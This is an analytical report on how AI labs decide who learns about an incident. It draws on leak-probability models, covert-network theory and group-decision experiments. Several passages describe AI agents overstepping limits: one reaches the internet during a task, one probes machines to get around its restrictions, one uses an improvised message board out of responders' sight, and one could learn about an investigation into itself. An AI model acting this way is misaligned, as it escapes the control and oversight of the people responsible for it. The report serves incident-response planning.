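# Need-to-Know Secrecy and Shared Awareness in AI Lab Incident Response

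## Need-to-know, shared awareness and AI emergencies

When staff at an AI company receive an alert about one of its models, someone has to decide who else to tell. The alert may come from an automated monitor, a customer complaint or an engineer who noticed something odd in a log. Telling only a few colleagues makes a leak less likely and keeps any attacker from learning how much the responders have worked out. But if the responders have the wrong explanation, telling more people makes it more likely that the facts reach an employee who would see the mistake.

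Responders usually have to decide whom to tell before they know what kind of event they are dealing with. Suppose a monitor detects a large flow of data leaving a research cluster, the machines on which a company trains and tests its models. Responders may not know at first whether an employee is copying a model, someone has misconfigured a backup, or an agent (an AI model that acts through tools over many steps) has found a way onto the internet while trying to finish a task. If they suspect an employee, they have good reason to keep quiet until they have identified the person, but if they suspect a bad backup, they should ask around.

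Established incident response practice covers only some AI emergencies. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, it already suits data leaks and privacy breaches, but model theft and misalignment (model behaviour that departs from what the developers intended) fall largely outside it. Responders lack clear ways to detect these events or attribute them to anyone. Without attribution, it is hard to know whom to exclude from information about the incident.

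This section is about secrecy among staff, which is a separate matter from secrecy towards the public and regulators. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, usefully distinguishes incident response from incident reporting. Response is the work of containing an event and recovering from it, while reporting is formally notifying an authority, generally because a law or agreement requires it. A company could brief every employee and tell no regulator, or promptly file a report that most of its own engineers never see. The two kinds of secrecy are still connected, because any employee who knows about an incident might talk to a journalist, and that worry can lead a company to tell fewer staff.

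### What the terms mean

Need-to-know is the rule that a person gets a piece of information only if their task requires it, whatever their rank or clearance. The rule comes from government. *Need-to-know*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a decision by an authorised holder of official information that someone else requires a specific part of it to carry out official duties. Leaving this decision to the holder is sensible for routine work, because the holder knows what the information is and can find out what the other person's duties are. It is less reliable in an emergency, because the holder has to guess whose knowledge bears on a problem that nobody yet understands, and a colleague who could help cannot ask for a fact she doesn't know exists.

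A compartment is a body of information open only to a named list of people. NIST defines compartmentalization as a "nonhierarchical grouping" that controls access more finely than classification levels do, so a junior engineer may have access to a compartment that a vice-president does not. AI companies have their own versions, such as the "information tenting" that OpenAI reportedly uses around projects. Responders can also create a compartment during an incident by opening a private chat channel and inviting a dozen people.

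Situational awareness is knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley gave the idea its standard form in 1995, and *Situational Awareness*, a summary from the engineers' association IEEE, sets out her three levels: perception, comprehension and projection. An engineer perceives a run of failed logins when she notices it. She begins to comprehend it when she connects it to a model test that started an hour earlier, and she projects when she works out that the password store is the likely next target. Each level depends on the one before. IEEE adds that in some accidents the operators had all the relevant data but failed to put it together, so people need to understand the facts as well as receive them.

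People responding to an incident together need a common operating picture, which is one continuously updated account of the incident that they all work from. The US Department of Energy's *Common Operating Picture (COP)* describes an overview that gives consistent information to supporting organisations and to the incident commander, a role in the Incident Command System, the standard US structure for running an emergency. Because that audience is limited, a common operating picture is compatible with need-to-know. Twelve people inside a compartment, for example, can all work from the same document. Conversely, a company can send hundreds of employees many messages and leave each with a different idea of what is going on. The Frontier Model Forum warns of a similar problem in sharing between organisations, where vague mandates can produce a lot of noise without context and still miss the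 people who most need to know.

### Four kinds of emergency

How much secrecy achieves depends on whether there is an adversary and where that adversary sits.

Theft is the clearest case for telling only a few people about an incident. A thief might want a company's training methods or a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up. Whoever copies the weights has the model. The thief may be a spy or an employee, and an employee can read the staff channels. Tucker (2026), in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*, reported that US prosecutors had charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recorder in an executive conference room, where managers might well discuss an incident. The company found the device on September 30, traced it to one employee and went to the FBI, which made the arrest the following week. If the company had told all staff on the day it found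 the device, it would also have told whoever planted it.

Thieves can also work from outside the company, though. IBTimes UK's *US Names Six Chinese AI Firms* (2026) reports that US agencies accused six China-based companies of extracting capabilities from American models on an industrial scale. This generally means sending a model many questions and training another model on the answers. It needs no accomplice on the staff, so withholding information from employees does less to stop it. The company has to protect its method of spotting these questions.

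When a customer misuses a model, the attacker is also outside the company. He might get the model to help with a cyberattack, or slip past its safeguards with a crafted prompt, known as a jailbreak. He must not learn which of his accounts the company has noticed or what gave him away, but few employees have any reason to tip him off, so the argument for silence among staff rests mostly on the risk of accidental leaks. The company can also split the information. Only a few people need the text of a working jailbreak, which is dangerous in itself, but many more can be told that one exists and which model it affects, with little added risk.

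When an AI agent acts outside its limits, responders may need to keep information from the model itself. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) describes the severe form of this loss of control inside a company as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the changes that AI makes to the company's own systems in time to prevent serious harm. Leaving a colleague off the list does not keep information from a model that can read the company's chat, documents or code. Secrecy then depends on where responders write things down, and they may need an out-of-band channel, a means of communication separate from the systems that may be compromised. Companies also investigate with their own models. According to the OpenAI statement that Tucker quotes, the company used its models to work out where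 the recorder had come from. If the suspect is itself a model, or a close relative of the one investigating, this practice could give it details of the investigation. But an agent in a closed test environment may be unable to see staff conversations, in which case hiding the investigation from most of the staff adds little protection against it.

AI incidents often involve no adversary. For example, a company releases an update, and the model starts flattering its users or making mistakes in calculations it used to get right. No adversary gains by learning what the responders know, but managers may still limit who is told because they are embarrassed or because lawyers worry about what employees will put in writing. Those motives can be reasonable, but people in the middle of an incident can easily confuse them with the need to keep information from an enemy.

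Company plans have not covered the four evenly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's then-current policy, which promised procedures for incident scenarios such as a pause in training when a model reaches a capability threshold, a security incident involving weights, and severe jailbreaks. These examples include theft and misuse but not a misbehaving agent. OpenAI was still adding a misalignment protocol to its response plan when it published its August 2026 technical report on an incident involving such an agent.

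### Who knows what inside a lab

Carlucci and colleagues found, when they tried to model a generic large AI developer, that these companies publish no single document setting out who controls what. They pieced it together from safety frameworks, descriptions of released models, laws and similar material. The division of knowledge below is also typical rather than specific to one company, and at a small company one person may cover several rows.

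| Group | What its members typically see | What they often lack |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Alerts, logins, network traffic, signs of an intruder | The purpose of a given training run or test |
| Infrastructure engineers | Outages, unusual load, changed settings, which services connect to which | Whether a strange load is hostile or just a heavy experiment |
| Researchers running the training or test | The task the model got, the safeguards they switched off for it, what normal output looks like | What the same model is doing elsewhere in the company |
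| Alignment staff | The model's written reasoning, earlier episodes of similar behaviour | Network evidence, and often the news that there is an incident |
| Legal | Duties to notify, contracts, what a court could later demand | The technical cause |
| Communications | What journalists and customers are already asking | Which facts are still in doubt |
| Executives | Other incidents, planned releases, talks with governments | The detail underneath a summary |

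Each sign of an AI emergency can have an innocent explanation when seen alone. Suppose an internal service becomes very slow. The infrastructure engineers assume heavy use and restart it. Security staff see one machine probing others, trace it to a test of hacking skills, and conclude that the probing is part of the test. The researcher in charge of the test knows that one of its tasks is impossible without a file from the internet, but she hasn't heard about the slowdown or the probing. An alignment researcher who knew all of this might recognise that a model was looking for a way around its restrictions. Nobody has lied or been careless, but the engineers, security staff and both researchers would need to share what they know before any of them saw the problem.

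The Frontier Model Forum has the developer's technical, legal and security teams lead the response, with outside specialists as needed. "Technical" can cover a wide or narrow range of staff. OpenAI concluded after its 2026 incident that recognising new kinds of agent behaviour can require alignment, safety, security and post-training staff to work together (post-training is the later stage of training, which does much to shape a model's behaviour).

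People responding to an emergency also need to know who may act. Carlucci and colleagues found that the public record covers monitoring and access controls fairly fully, but coordination much less. Four functions had no named owner, including incident reporting and the authority to pause, restrict or reroute a model. They add that owners may exist inside the companies without appearing in public documents. If an employee can't find the owner either, she won't know whom to give her information to.

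### Withheld, no route, misjudged

An incident in which the right person never acted looks much the same from outside, whatever the cause. Someone may have withheld the information, as when a manager decides not to tell the alignment team or follows a standing rule against telling them. There may have been no channel for the information, as when an engineer notices something odd and is willing to report it but doesn't know who should be told. Or people may have had the information and misjudged what it meant.

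The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Sending alerts to more people addresses withholding, but it doesn't help when a responder reads an alert and dismisses it, and the extra messages might make the next alert easier to miss. When a signal has no route to someone with the authority to act on it, the remedy is an escalation path. Misjudgement is harder to fix and may require people with different expertise, or a second reader who does not share the first one's assumptions.

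Withholding and the missing route both fall under the first entry in Endsley's list of errors, "data was not available". *Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care*, a study of 200 reported hospital incidents, reproduces the list. Most of the later entries, such as failing to monitor data, forgetting it, applying the wrong mental model and projecting a current trend too far, are misjudgement in a broad sense. The first entry covers both because the list describes errors from the operator's side, and it makes no difference to an operator why the data never came. An investigator also has to ask whether anyone decided that the operator should not have the data.

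Real cases involve a mix of failures. In the 2026 incident, an internal team noticed in late May that an agent was using an improvised message board, yet OpenAI writes that the board's existence was "not apparent" to the leaders handling a related alert on July 5. There may have been no route for passing the information on, the people who first saw the board may have misjudged it, or some of both. Secrecy can also cause the other failures indirectly. Employees used to compartments may stop asking questions, and people who hold half the facts are more likely to misread them. The best an investigator can do is probably to ask which single change would have altered the outcome.

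The available evidence differs in how well it can answer that question. Formal theory can be used to calculate when telling one more person does more harm than good, provided someone supplies the numbers. Experimenters can give all the facts to every member of one group, divide them among the members of another, and compare the decisions, but their subjects are often strangers who spend an hour together with little at stake. Hospital teams have trained people and real stakes but no adversary, so studies of them are more relevant to faulty models than to theft. Official inquiries into intelligence and military failures do cover cases with an adversary, and their documents and testimony can sometimes establish that a particular person withheld a report. But investigators start from a disaster and already know which warning mattered. Corporate cyber incidents are closer to a lab's daily circumstances,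 and interviews with responders can reveal habits that no policy mentions, as far as people remember them and are willing to admit them. Written doctrine and policy set out what staff should do but don't show that it works. The record at AI companies is the most direct evidence, but it is thin, and much of it comes from the companies' own accounts.

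## Theory: what secrecy gains and what it costs

The choice of how many people to tell depends largely on two probabilities. Suppose responders have settled on a wrong explanation of an incident and tell n colleagues. Each colleague has a chance p of leaking and a chance q of spotting the error, whatever the others do. All n keep quiet with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Likewise, the chance that at least one of them spots the error is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

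The figures below are illustrative and do not come from any company. They assume that one person in 500 leaks (p = 0.002) and one in 20 sees the mistake (q = 0.05). In the expected loss, a missed error counts as 1 and a leak as either 1 or 10.

| People told | Chance of a leak | Chance someone spots the error | Expected loss, equal costs | Expected loss, leak ten times as costly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
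| 5 | 1.0% | 22.6% | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| 19 | 3.7% | 62.3% | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| 50 | 9.5% | 92.3% | 0.17 | 1.03 |
| 66 | 12.4% | 96.6% | 0.16 | 1.27 |
| 500 | 63.2% | nearly 100% | 0.63 | 6.32 |

Going from 5 people to 50 adds about 70 percentage points to the chance that someone spots the error, but it also makes a leak somewhat more likely. Going from 50 to 500 adds less than 8 points to the chance of spotting the error and more than 50 to the chance of a leak.

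To find the best number, consider one more colleague when n already know. She makes a difference to secrecy only if the others all keep quiet and she leaks, which has probability p(1 − p)ⁿ. She makes a difference to the diagnosis only if the others all miss the error and she sees it, which has probability q(1 − q)ⁿ. If a leak costs L and a missed error costs M, she is worth telling as long as

q(1 − q)ⁿ × M > p(1 − p)ⁿ × L.

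Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

n < ln(qM / pL) ÷ ln((1 − p) / (1 − q)).

If a leak is as harmful as a missed error, the right-hand side is ln 25 ÷ ln 1.0505, or 65.3, so the best number of people to tell is 66. If a leak is ten times as harmful, the right-hand side falls to ln 2.5 ÷ ln 1.0505, or 18.6, and the best number is 19. If a leak is more than 25 times as harmful, even the first colleague isn't worth telling.

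If a leak and a missed error are equally harmful, the responder doesn't need to choose a precise number, since telling anywhere from 50 to 100 people gives an expected loss below 0.19. The responder's confidence in the explanation matters more. The model assumes the explanation is wrong. If the chance of that is only one in ten, a missed error counts for a tenth as much, which has the same effect as making a leak ten times as harmful, and the best number falls from 66 to 19. Overconfident responders will therefore tell too few people, even though they most need a colleague to contradict them.

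### How often people leak

Grimes (2016) made the best-known attempt to estimate p in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, a study of how long a large group could keep a secret such as a faked moon landing. He took p to be each person's chance of giving the secret away in a year, and treated φ = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ as the expected number of fatal leaks per year. The chance of exposure within t years is then 1 − e^(−φt).

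Grimes estimated p from three exposed secrets, assuming that each had at least a 50% chance of coming out by the time it did. The first was PRISM, an internet surveillance programme at the US National Security Agency (NSA), for which he counted 30,000 people over six years. The second was the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated (6,700 people, 25 years). Both give about 4 leaks per million people per year. The third, unsound forensic work at the FBI (500 people, six years), gives 245 per million, about 60 times the rate of the other two. At the lowest rate, about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with a 5% chance of exposure.

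These estimates are weak. Grimes deliberately counted the NSA's entire staff to get a lower bound on p. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, objects that only hundreds of people, or even tens, may have known. If 300 knew instead of 30,000, each was about a hundred times as likely to leak as Grimes estimated. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, points to a bias in the other direction, since Grimes used only secrets that came out and nobody can count the ones that didn't. There is no reason to expect the two biases to cancel.

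Hagen also discusses the philosopher M Dentith's objection that the people who exposed these secrets were not conspirators. Hagen replies that they did at least work inside the institutions concerned. For an AI company, this means a leak can come from an employee who was never on the list but came across the secret and objected to it.

The formula also has problems. Robbins describes a calculus error in the treatment of groups that shrink as members die, which Grimes's *Correction* (2016) fixed. The main results still held because they assumed a group of constant size. Even after the correction, φ can never exceed 1, so a secret known to everyone on Earth would still have a 37% chance of lasting a year. This limit makes little difference for a secret known to a few hundred people.

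The best number of people to tell is not very sensitive to p. With equal costs, replacing 0.002 with Grimes's highest rate raises the number from 66 to 105. Using his lowest rate, almost 500 times smaller than 0.002, raises it to 184. The number grows slowly as p falls because it depends on the logarithm of q/p, so responders can choose a sensible size even if their guess at p is wrong by a factor of ten.

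A company may not need silence for long, either. Hagen cites the philosopher David Coady's point that many secrets only need to last until they have served their purpose. At Grimes's highest rate, 500 people would have about a 0.4% chance of leaking within two weeks. Planning on that figure would be rash because, as Robbins notes, two of Grimes's three cases come from law enforcement and security services, where people face heavy penalties for talking. p also doesn't cover a thief on the staff. If one employee in 1,000 is the thief and responders brief 50 at random, they have a 5% chance of briefing the thief, even if the other 49 are discreet.

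### Who talks to whom

People who know about an incident have to discuss it, and an adversary who reads some of their messages can work out who is involved. In *The influence of secrecy on the communication structure of covert networks*, Lindelauf, Borm and Hamers (2009) looked for the pattern of links between members of a covert organisation that best balances secrecy against the flow of information.

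*A review of mechanistic and data-driven models of terrorism and radicalization* (2019) gives their measures. In a group of n members, information is n(n − 1) divided by the total number of steps messages must take to get from each member to every other. It is 1 if everyone talks directly to everyone else, and it falls as messages take longer routes. Secrecy is the average share of the group that stays hidden after an adversary identifies one member. In the simplest case, the adversary is equally likely to find anyone, and then detects each of that person's links with probability r. Finding a member with d links leaves, on average, (n − 1 − rd)/n of the group hidden. The overall score is information multiplied by secrecy.

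In a group of ten organized as a star, one coordinator talks to each of the other nine, who do not talk among themselves.

| Pattern | Information | Secrecy, r = 0.2 | Score, r = 0.2 | Secrecy, r = 0.8 | Score, r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone talks to everyone | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Star | 0.56 | 0.86 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.42 |

For any group of more than two, these patterns tie when r is one half. Open conversation is best below that, and the star above it.

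The star loses its advantage if well-connected members are easier to find, because the coordinator is then the member most likely to be identified, and finding her exposes everyone else. Lindelauf and colleagues found that the best structures are then a ring with some extra links, or a wheel, in which a ring surrounds a central member. If the group cares about its slowest message rather than the average one, the best designs look more like a windmill, with small clusters around a centre.

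At an AI company, r is high if an agent can read the staff chat, so responders should keep discussion to a minimum and go through a coordinator. An out-of-band channel lowers r and lets the same people talk freely. A company that sets up such a channel before an incident can avoid some of the secrecy it would otherwise need among responders.

The theory leaves out a good deal. The main secret is usually what responders have found out, not their names. The information measure also counts the delay from relaying a message but not the loss or distortion of its content. *Action, not sharing, is key to intelligence gathering* (Sims and Gallucci, 2010) compares intelligence sharing to the game of Telephone, in which players drop or garble facts. In a star, every fact that travels between two specialists goes through the coordinator, who may not understand it.

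The evidence from real covert groups is mixed. *On heterogeneous covert networks* reports that the framework explains most aspects of the network behind the 2002 Bali bombing, although some contacts were riskier than others. But the 2019 review also describes an analysis of the groups that attacked Madrid and five places in South East Asia. These groups became more tightly connected as they prepared to act and seem to have reorganised little for secrecy. The data are also poor. *In the Shadow of Silence* (2025) points out that researchers cannot survey a covert network directly, and that their information has passed through several observers who may have misread or censored it.

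### Shared mistakes

The leak-and-catch model's most misleading assumption about extra readers is that 50 colleagues provide 50 separate chances to spot an error. In practice, they may all read the same briefing. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the briefing leads everyone who reads it to the wrong explanation. Then the chance that 50 people spot the error falls from 92% to 46%, and no number of extra readers can raise it above 50%. The chance of a leak stays at 9.5%.

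If the group is split so that two people separately prepare briefings for 25 colleagues each, and each briefing has an independent 50% chance of misleading its readers, the chance that someone spots the error rises to 59%. The risk of a leak doesn't change, because the same number of people know.

Garicano and Posner (2005), in *Intelligence failures*, use organisational economics to examine the same difficulty in two cases, the failure to prevent the September 11 attacks and the mistaken belief that Iraq had kept weapons of mass destruction. They link the first to agencies that did not share information. More centralised intelligence would improve sharing, but they argue that it also increases herding, in which people follow each other's conclusions and neglect their own evidence. The Iraq error looks more like herding, and circulating the mistaken consensus more widely would not have corrected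 it.

In a standard economics example of herding, engineers judge an alert in turn. Each has private evidence that is right 70% of the time and hears the earlier verdicts but not the reasons for them. If the first two both call the alert a harmless test, the third should agree even if her own evidence points the other way, because their two verdicts outweigh her one piece of evidence. Everyone after her is in the same position. The group settles on the wrong answer about 16% of the time, however many engineers join. If 51 engineers judged the alert separately and then took a majority vote, they would be wrong well under 1% of the time.

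Responders who want a real check on their thinking should send a colleague the logs before they send their theory. Raw logs may reveal how a company's monitors work, which a summary would not, but a company that shares only its conclusions for the sake of secrecy loses much of the benefit of telling people.

The model also assumes that spotting an error is enough to get it corrected. *Fallibility in Human Organizations* (1991) argues more generally that an organisation's mistakes depend on how it combines individual judgements as well as on how good those judgements are. If an engineer has to convince three managers in a row, and each accepts a correct warning 80% of the time, about half of correct warnings get through. With 50 people told, the chance of a useful correction drops from 92% to about 47%. Letting anyone raise the alarm directly avoids this but causes more false alarms.

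People can also have reasons to keep a correct judgement to themselves. *Why organizations fail* (Garicano and Rayo, 2015) separates failures in which people lack information from those in which they do not want to act in the organisation's interest. A summary of the survey by SIOE, a society for organisational economists, gives the example of staff who do not send important information because it might create a paper trail, and their superiors want to be able to deny having known. Such an employee is on the need-to-know list and understands the problem, but does not help catch the error.

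### The missing fact

So far every colleague has had the same chance of seeing the mistake. Often, though, one person holds the fact that reveals it, like the researcher who knows that a test cannot be solved without a file from the internet. Choosing the right team then helps far more than telling more people. If she is one of 500 employees and responders pick 50 at random, they have a 10% chance of including her. Telling 250 would raise that to 50%, but with a 39% chance of a leak. If responders can work out that she must belong to a particular team of 20, telling that whole team is certain to reach her, with a leak risk of about 4%.

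Reaching her may still not be enough, since groups in experiments tend to discuss what everyone already knows. The harder problem is that responders often don't know which team to ask. The sociologist Diane Vaughan explained how this happens in her study of the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the seals in the booster rockets. Specialists held the details, and each level of review passed a shorter account up to the next, in which the damage appeared as an acceptable risk. Vaughan did not conclude that managers had conspired to hide the damage. She used the term structural secrecy to describe how the division of labour keeps people from knowing things even when nobody is hiding them.

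According to SecurityInfoWatch, the organisational researcher Roderick Kramer made a similar argument about the September 11 failures. He argued that the breakdowns between agencies were of a kind found in other large bureaucracies and could not be explained by bad or lazy staff.

Structural secrecy is a persuasive account of how information gets lost, but it applies almost too widely. Every large organisation divides its labour and shortens its reports, including those that avoid disasters. After an accident, an investigator can nearly always find a file that would have helped someone who never saw it. The idea is therefore more useful for finding where a company might lose information than for predicting whether the company will fail.

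A person can leak a document without understanding it, but has to understand it to spot an error. If only 30% of the people on a list can follow the technical details, the average chance that any one of them spots the error, q, falls from 0.05 to 0.015, and the chance that at least one of 50 people spots it falls from 92% to 53%. The risk of a leak stays the same, so a company that adds people to an incident channel without helping them understand it takes on the full risk for about half the benefit.

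In 2006 the ergonomics researcher Neville Stanton and his colleagues proposed a theory of distributed situation awareness, in which not everyone needs the full picture. It treats awareness as a property of the whole system of people and equipment. Members may hold very different pictures of a situation, provided the pictures are compatible, and members communicate to keep them compatible. This suits need-to-know well. A lawyer can work out which authorities to notify without reading the text of a jailbreak, and the engineer who blocks it doesn't need to know the notification deadline.

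Mica Endsley, whose three levels of awareness Stanton's group was moving away from, has objected that a screen can hold data but isn't aware of anything. That objection is partly about words. She also argues that people who work together need the same understanding of whatever their jobs have in common. This second point matters more in an emergency, when people may not yet know what their jobs have in common.

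Two teams can also have compatible pictures of an event that are both wrong. In the earlier example of the slow service, the infrastructure engineers and the security staff each had an innocent explanation, and because the explanations did not conflict, neither group had a reason to call the other. Stanton's approach works best when someone already understands the event well enough to decide who needs which part of the evidence. Until then, a few people from different teams probably need to look at all of it together.

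### Extra guards

Telling more people can also make each of them less useful. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* summarises two findings from social psychology. People are less likely to act when they believe others will, and in an unclear situation they are reassured when nobody else looks worried. An engineer who sees an odd log in a channel of 200 people may reasonably assume that someone more senior has already checked it.

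If this effect is strong, it can cancel the benefit of adding people. Suppose each person in a group of 10 has a 5% chance of spotting the error and speaking up, and this chance halves whenever the group doubles. Ten people then catch the error 40% of the time and 100 people 39%, while the chance of a leak rises from 2% to 18%. The real effect may be weaker, and a company can reduce it by assigning each possible explanation to a named person to check.

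Ghaffarzadegan was testing an argument by the political scientist Scott Sagan. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Sagan considered the rush to put more guards on American nuclear facilities after September 11 and gave three reasons why they might make the sites less secure. Guards may shirk because they rely on each other. People may take bigger risks when a system feels safer, which Sagan called overcompensation. And any additional guard could be working for the enemy.

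Engineers call this last kind of danger a common-mode error, a fault that disables the whole system at once. In Ghaffarzadegan's example, adding engines to an aircraft lowers the chance that all of them stop, but raises the chance that at least one catches fire and brings the aircraft down. The mathematics is the same as in the leak-and-catch model, with a treacherous guard in place of a leaker.

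Ghaffarzadegan simulated a site that hires guards whenever people think it is less secure than it should be. Security first improved, then fell before reaching the desired level because the new guards included infiltrators. Managers responded by hiring still more guards. Shirking wasted effort and made the infiltration problem worse. Overcompensation did not cause a backfire by itself but left the site more vulnerable to one. However, the simulation assumed that managers' capacity to supervise guards stayed constant as the force grew, and this assumption accounts for much of the result. Sagan's warning also applies less directly to a company briefing employees it has already vetted, because the company is not recruiting strangers.

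Other specialists doubted the original argument, and Ghaffarzadegan reports some of their objections. Yellman thought Sagan had overstated the pitfalls. Apostolakis questioned whether guards count as redundancy at all, since one guard, unlike a spare engine, may not be able to do the whole job alone. The same applies to people responding to an AI incident, since a security engineer and an alignment researcher cannot do each other's jobs. A company that already has five security engineers on a case will usually gain more from telling one alignment researcher than from telling a sixth engineer, at about the same risk of a leak.

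## Group experiments on scattered information

Telling an alignment researcher about an incident does little good if she never mentions the one fact her colleagues lack. Psychologists have studied this problem since the 1980s with a task called a hidden profile, in which a group can find the right answer only by pooling facts that each member holds alone. The groups are small and the problems are invented. But because the experimenter decides who receives which fact, she can tell exactly what a group failed to use, which investigators of real incidents can rarely do.

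### Dealing out the facts

Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, explain the design with a group of three choosing between options A and B. Seven facts support A and four support B, all equally convincing. Everyone receives all four facts for B and one fact for A, and the other six facts for A are divided among the members, two each. The table applies these numbers to an imagined incident in which data is leaving a research cluster. Option A is that an agent is sending the data, and option B is that a faulty backup is sending it.

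| Member | Facts pointing to an agent | Facts pointing to a backup | What she concludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security engineer | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | Backup, 4 to 3 |
| Infrastructure engineer | 1, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | Backup, 4 to 3 |
| Researcher | 1, 6, 7 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | Backup, 4 to 3 |
| All three together | 1 to 7 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | Agent, 7 to 4 |

If the group voted at the start, everyone would choose the same wrong answer. The researcher could change that by mentioning just her two private facts, because each of her colleagues would then count five facts for the agent against four for the backup.

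In the experiment, students met in groups of four to choose the best of three invented candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points and each rival had four. In 18 groups, every member read the full profiles. In the other 38, each member read only two of A's good points but all of his bad ones, although the members together had all the information. A won in 83% of the fully informed groups and 18% of the others.

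Discussion mostly strengthened what people already believed. In the groups that Stasser and Titus had steered towards one of A's rivals, support for that rival rose from 61% of members before the discussion to 75% afterwards, while support for A fell from 25% to 20%. Seven groups with scattered facts chose A, but each had started with at least two members who favoured him. Groups divided between the two weaker candidates did no better, although Stasser and Titus had expected disagreement to bring out more facts.

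These students were free to share everything they knew, and the experimenters had warned them that other members might know things they didn't. Still, the facts that only some members knew had little influence on the decision. A company that opens a compartment and tells everyone to speak freely has created roughly the same conditions as Stasser and Titus did.

Widely known facts come up more often partly because more people can mention them. If each person who knows a fact has a 30% chance of mentioning it, a fact known to one person has a 30% chance of coming up, while a fact known to all four members of a group has a 76% chance. People also tend to argue for the option they prefer, so they bring up the facts that support it. Compartments make this worse because they leave some facts known to only one person in the room.

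The students handed back their profiles before the discussion and had to rely on memory, which made their task harder in one respect than that of responders, who can keep the logs open. "Best" also meant only that more of the listed points favoured A, since no election result could show whether the choice was correct.

### What the later studies add

The pattern held up in a 2012 meta-analysis of 65 hidden-profile studies by Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod. Groups whose facts were scattered among members were about eight times less likely to reach the right answer than groups whose members all had every fact. Groups also talked far more about the facts they had in common. *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (2026) cites this work and concludes that "distributed possession is not yet collective availability".

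Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, asked groups of three to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. Members spent more of the discussion on what they all knew, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of the decision.

*Information Sharing and Team Performance* (Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch, 2009) analyzed a broader set of 72 studies covering 4,795 groups. It distinguished sharing facts that others lack from general openness, such as keeping colleagues up to date. Sharing unique facts had a correlation of 0.50 with team performance, and openness had one of 0.32, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Openness was more closely related to how well the team held together. Frequent status updates during an incident may therefore help morale more than they help the team diagnose the problem.

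These are correlations from studies that used different methods. Studies of unique facts were mostly experiments with temporary groups, while studies of openness often relied on existing teams' ratings of themselves. The correlation also fell to 0.21 when researchers measured performance by objective results such as profitability or a simulation score. Sharing probably does matter, but 0.50 is not a measure of how much a company can expect to gain from it.

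Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch also found that teams shared more when their members were alike and when more of them could have found the answer alone. The teams with the most to gain from sharing therefore share the least, and the researchers name emergency response among the fields where this matters. An incident team at an AI company is supposed to be a mix of specialists, so on this evidence someone has to get them to talk. Teams did share more when the discussion had a set structure, such as an instruction to review all the information before deciding.

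Sharing every fact may not help if people have already picked an answer, because they tend to give more weight to facts that support it. Experiments on this effect suggest that almost half of groups would fail a hidden profile even if members shared every relevant fact. In a real incident, such a failure would count as misjudgement. The risk of it is another reason to send colleagues the logs before sending them a theory.

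It is less clear whether responders should meet in a room or a chat channel. Lu and her colleagues found that the medium made no difference to how much groups pooled unique facts. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation Of Virtuality And Information Sharing In Teams* (2011), which covers 94 studies, reports that working virtually improves the sharing of unique information but makes teams less open in general.

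### Analysts with attack reports

Rajivan's 2014 dissertation, *Information Pooling Bias in Collaborative Cyber Forensics*, describes the experiment closest to incident response. He later published the results with his supervisor, Nancy Cooke. He trained 30 teams of three novices to act as cyber-defence analysts and gave each analyst eight attack reports. Four described incidents that also appeared in at least one teammate's reports. Two were unique pieces of larger attacks, and the team could recognise each attack only by combining one piece from each analyst. The other two were unrelated to anything else. The analysts had ten minutes to read the reports and 25 minutes to discuss them, with the reports still in hand.

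In the first session, all the teams worked from presentation slides. Shared incidents made up 63% of their mentions and unique pieces 16%. Some imbalance was inevitable, because the teams had received twice as many reports about shared incidents as about unique pieces, but they mentioned the shared incidents nearly four times as often. They could consult their reports throughout, so poor memory can't be the whole explanation.

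For the second session, Rajivan gave ten teams slides again, another ten a wiki where they could look up each other's reports, and another ten a display he had designed. The display showed the reports as cards, drew lines between related ones, and greyed out a card once the team had discussed it for a while. Analysts could put cards away when they had finished with them.

| Second session | Slides | Wiki | Display |
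|---|---|---|---|
| Share of mentions about shared incidents | 63% | 67% | 50% |
| Share of mentions about unique pieces | 19% | 17% | 30% |
| Unique pieces the team detected, out of six | 1.8 | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Shared-incident score | 9.6 | 11.0 | 10.5 |

The wiki result is more relevant to need-to-know secrecy than the display's success. With the wiki, every analyst could open every report, but the teams did no better than with slides. A company that puts all its incident notes in a searchable document has removed a restriction on access, but the infrastructure engineer still has to think of looking in the alignment team's notes.

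The display improved detection of the scattered attacks without making the work feel harder. The benefit would probably be much smaller in practice, because Rajivan entered the links between reports by hand from the scenario he had written, which gave the teams part of the solution. During a real incident, software would have to find those links before anyone understood the attack, and it would draw some false ones. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of the lines from that of greying out old topics. Greying out would be easy to copy in a meeting, where the chair can close a subject and ask what hasn't come up yet.

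### Too much contact

So far the trouble has been too little exchange of facts. Exchanging opinions all the time causes a different problem.

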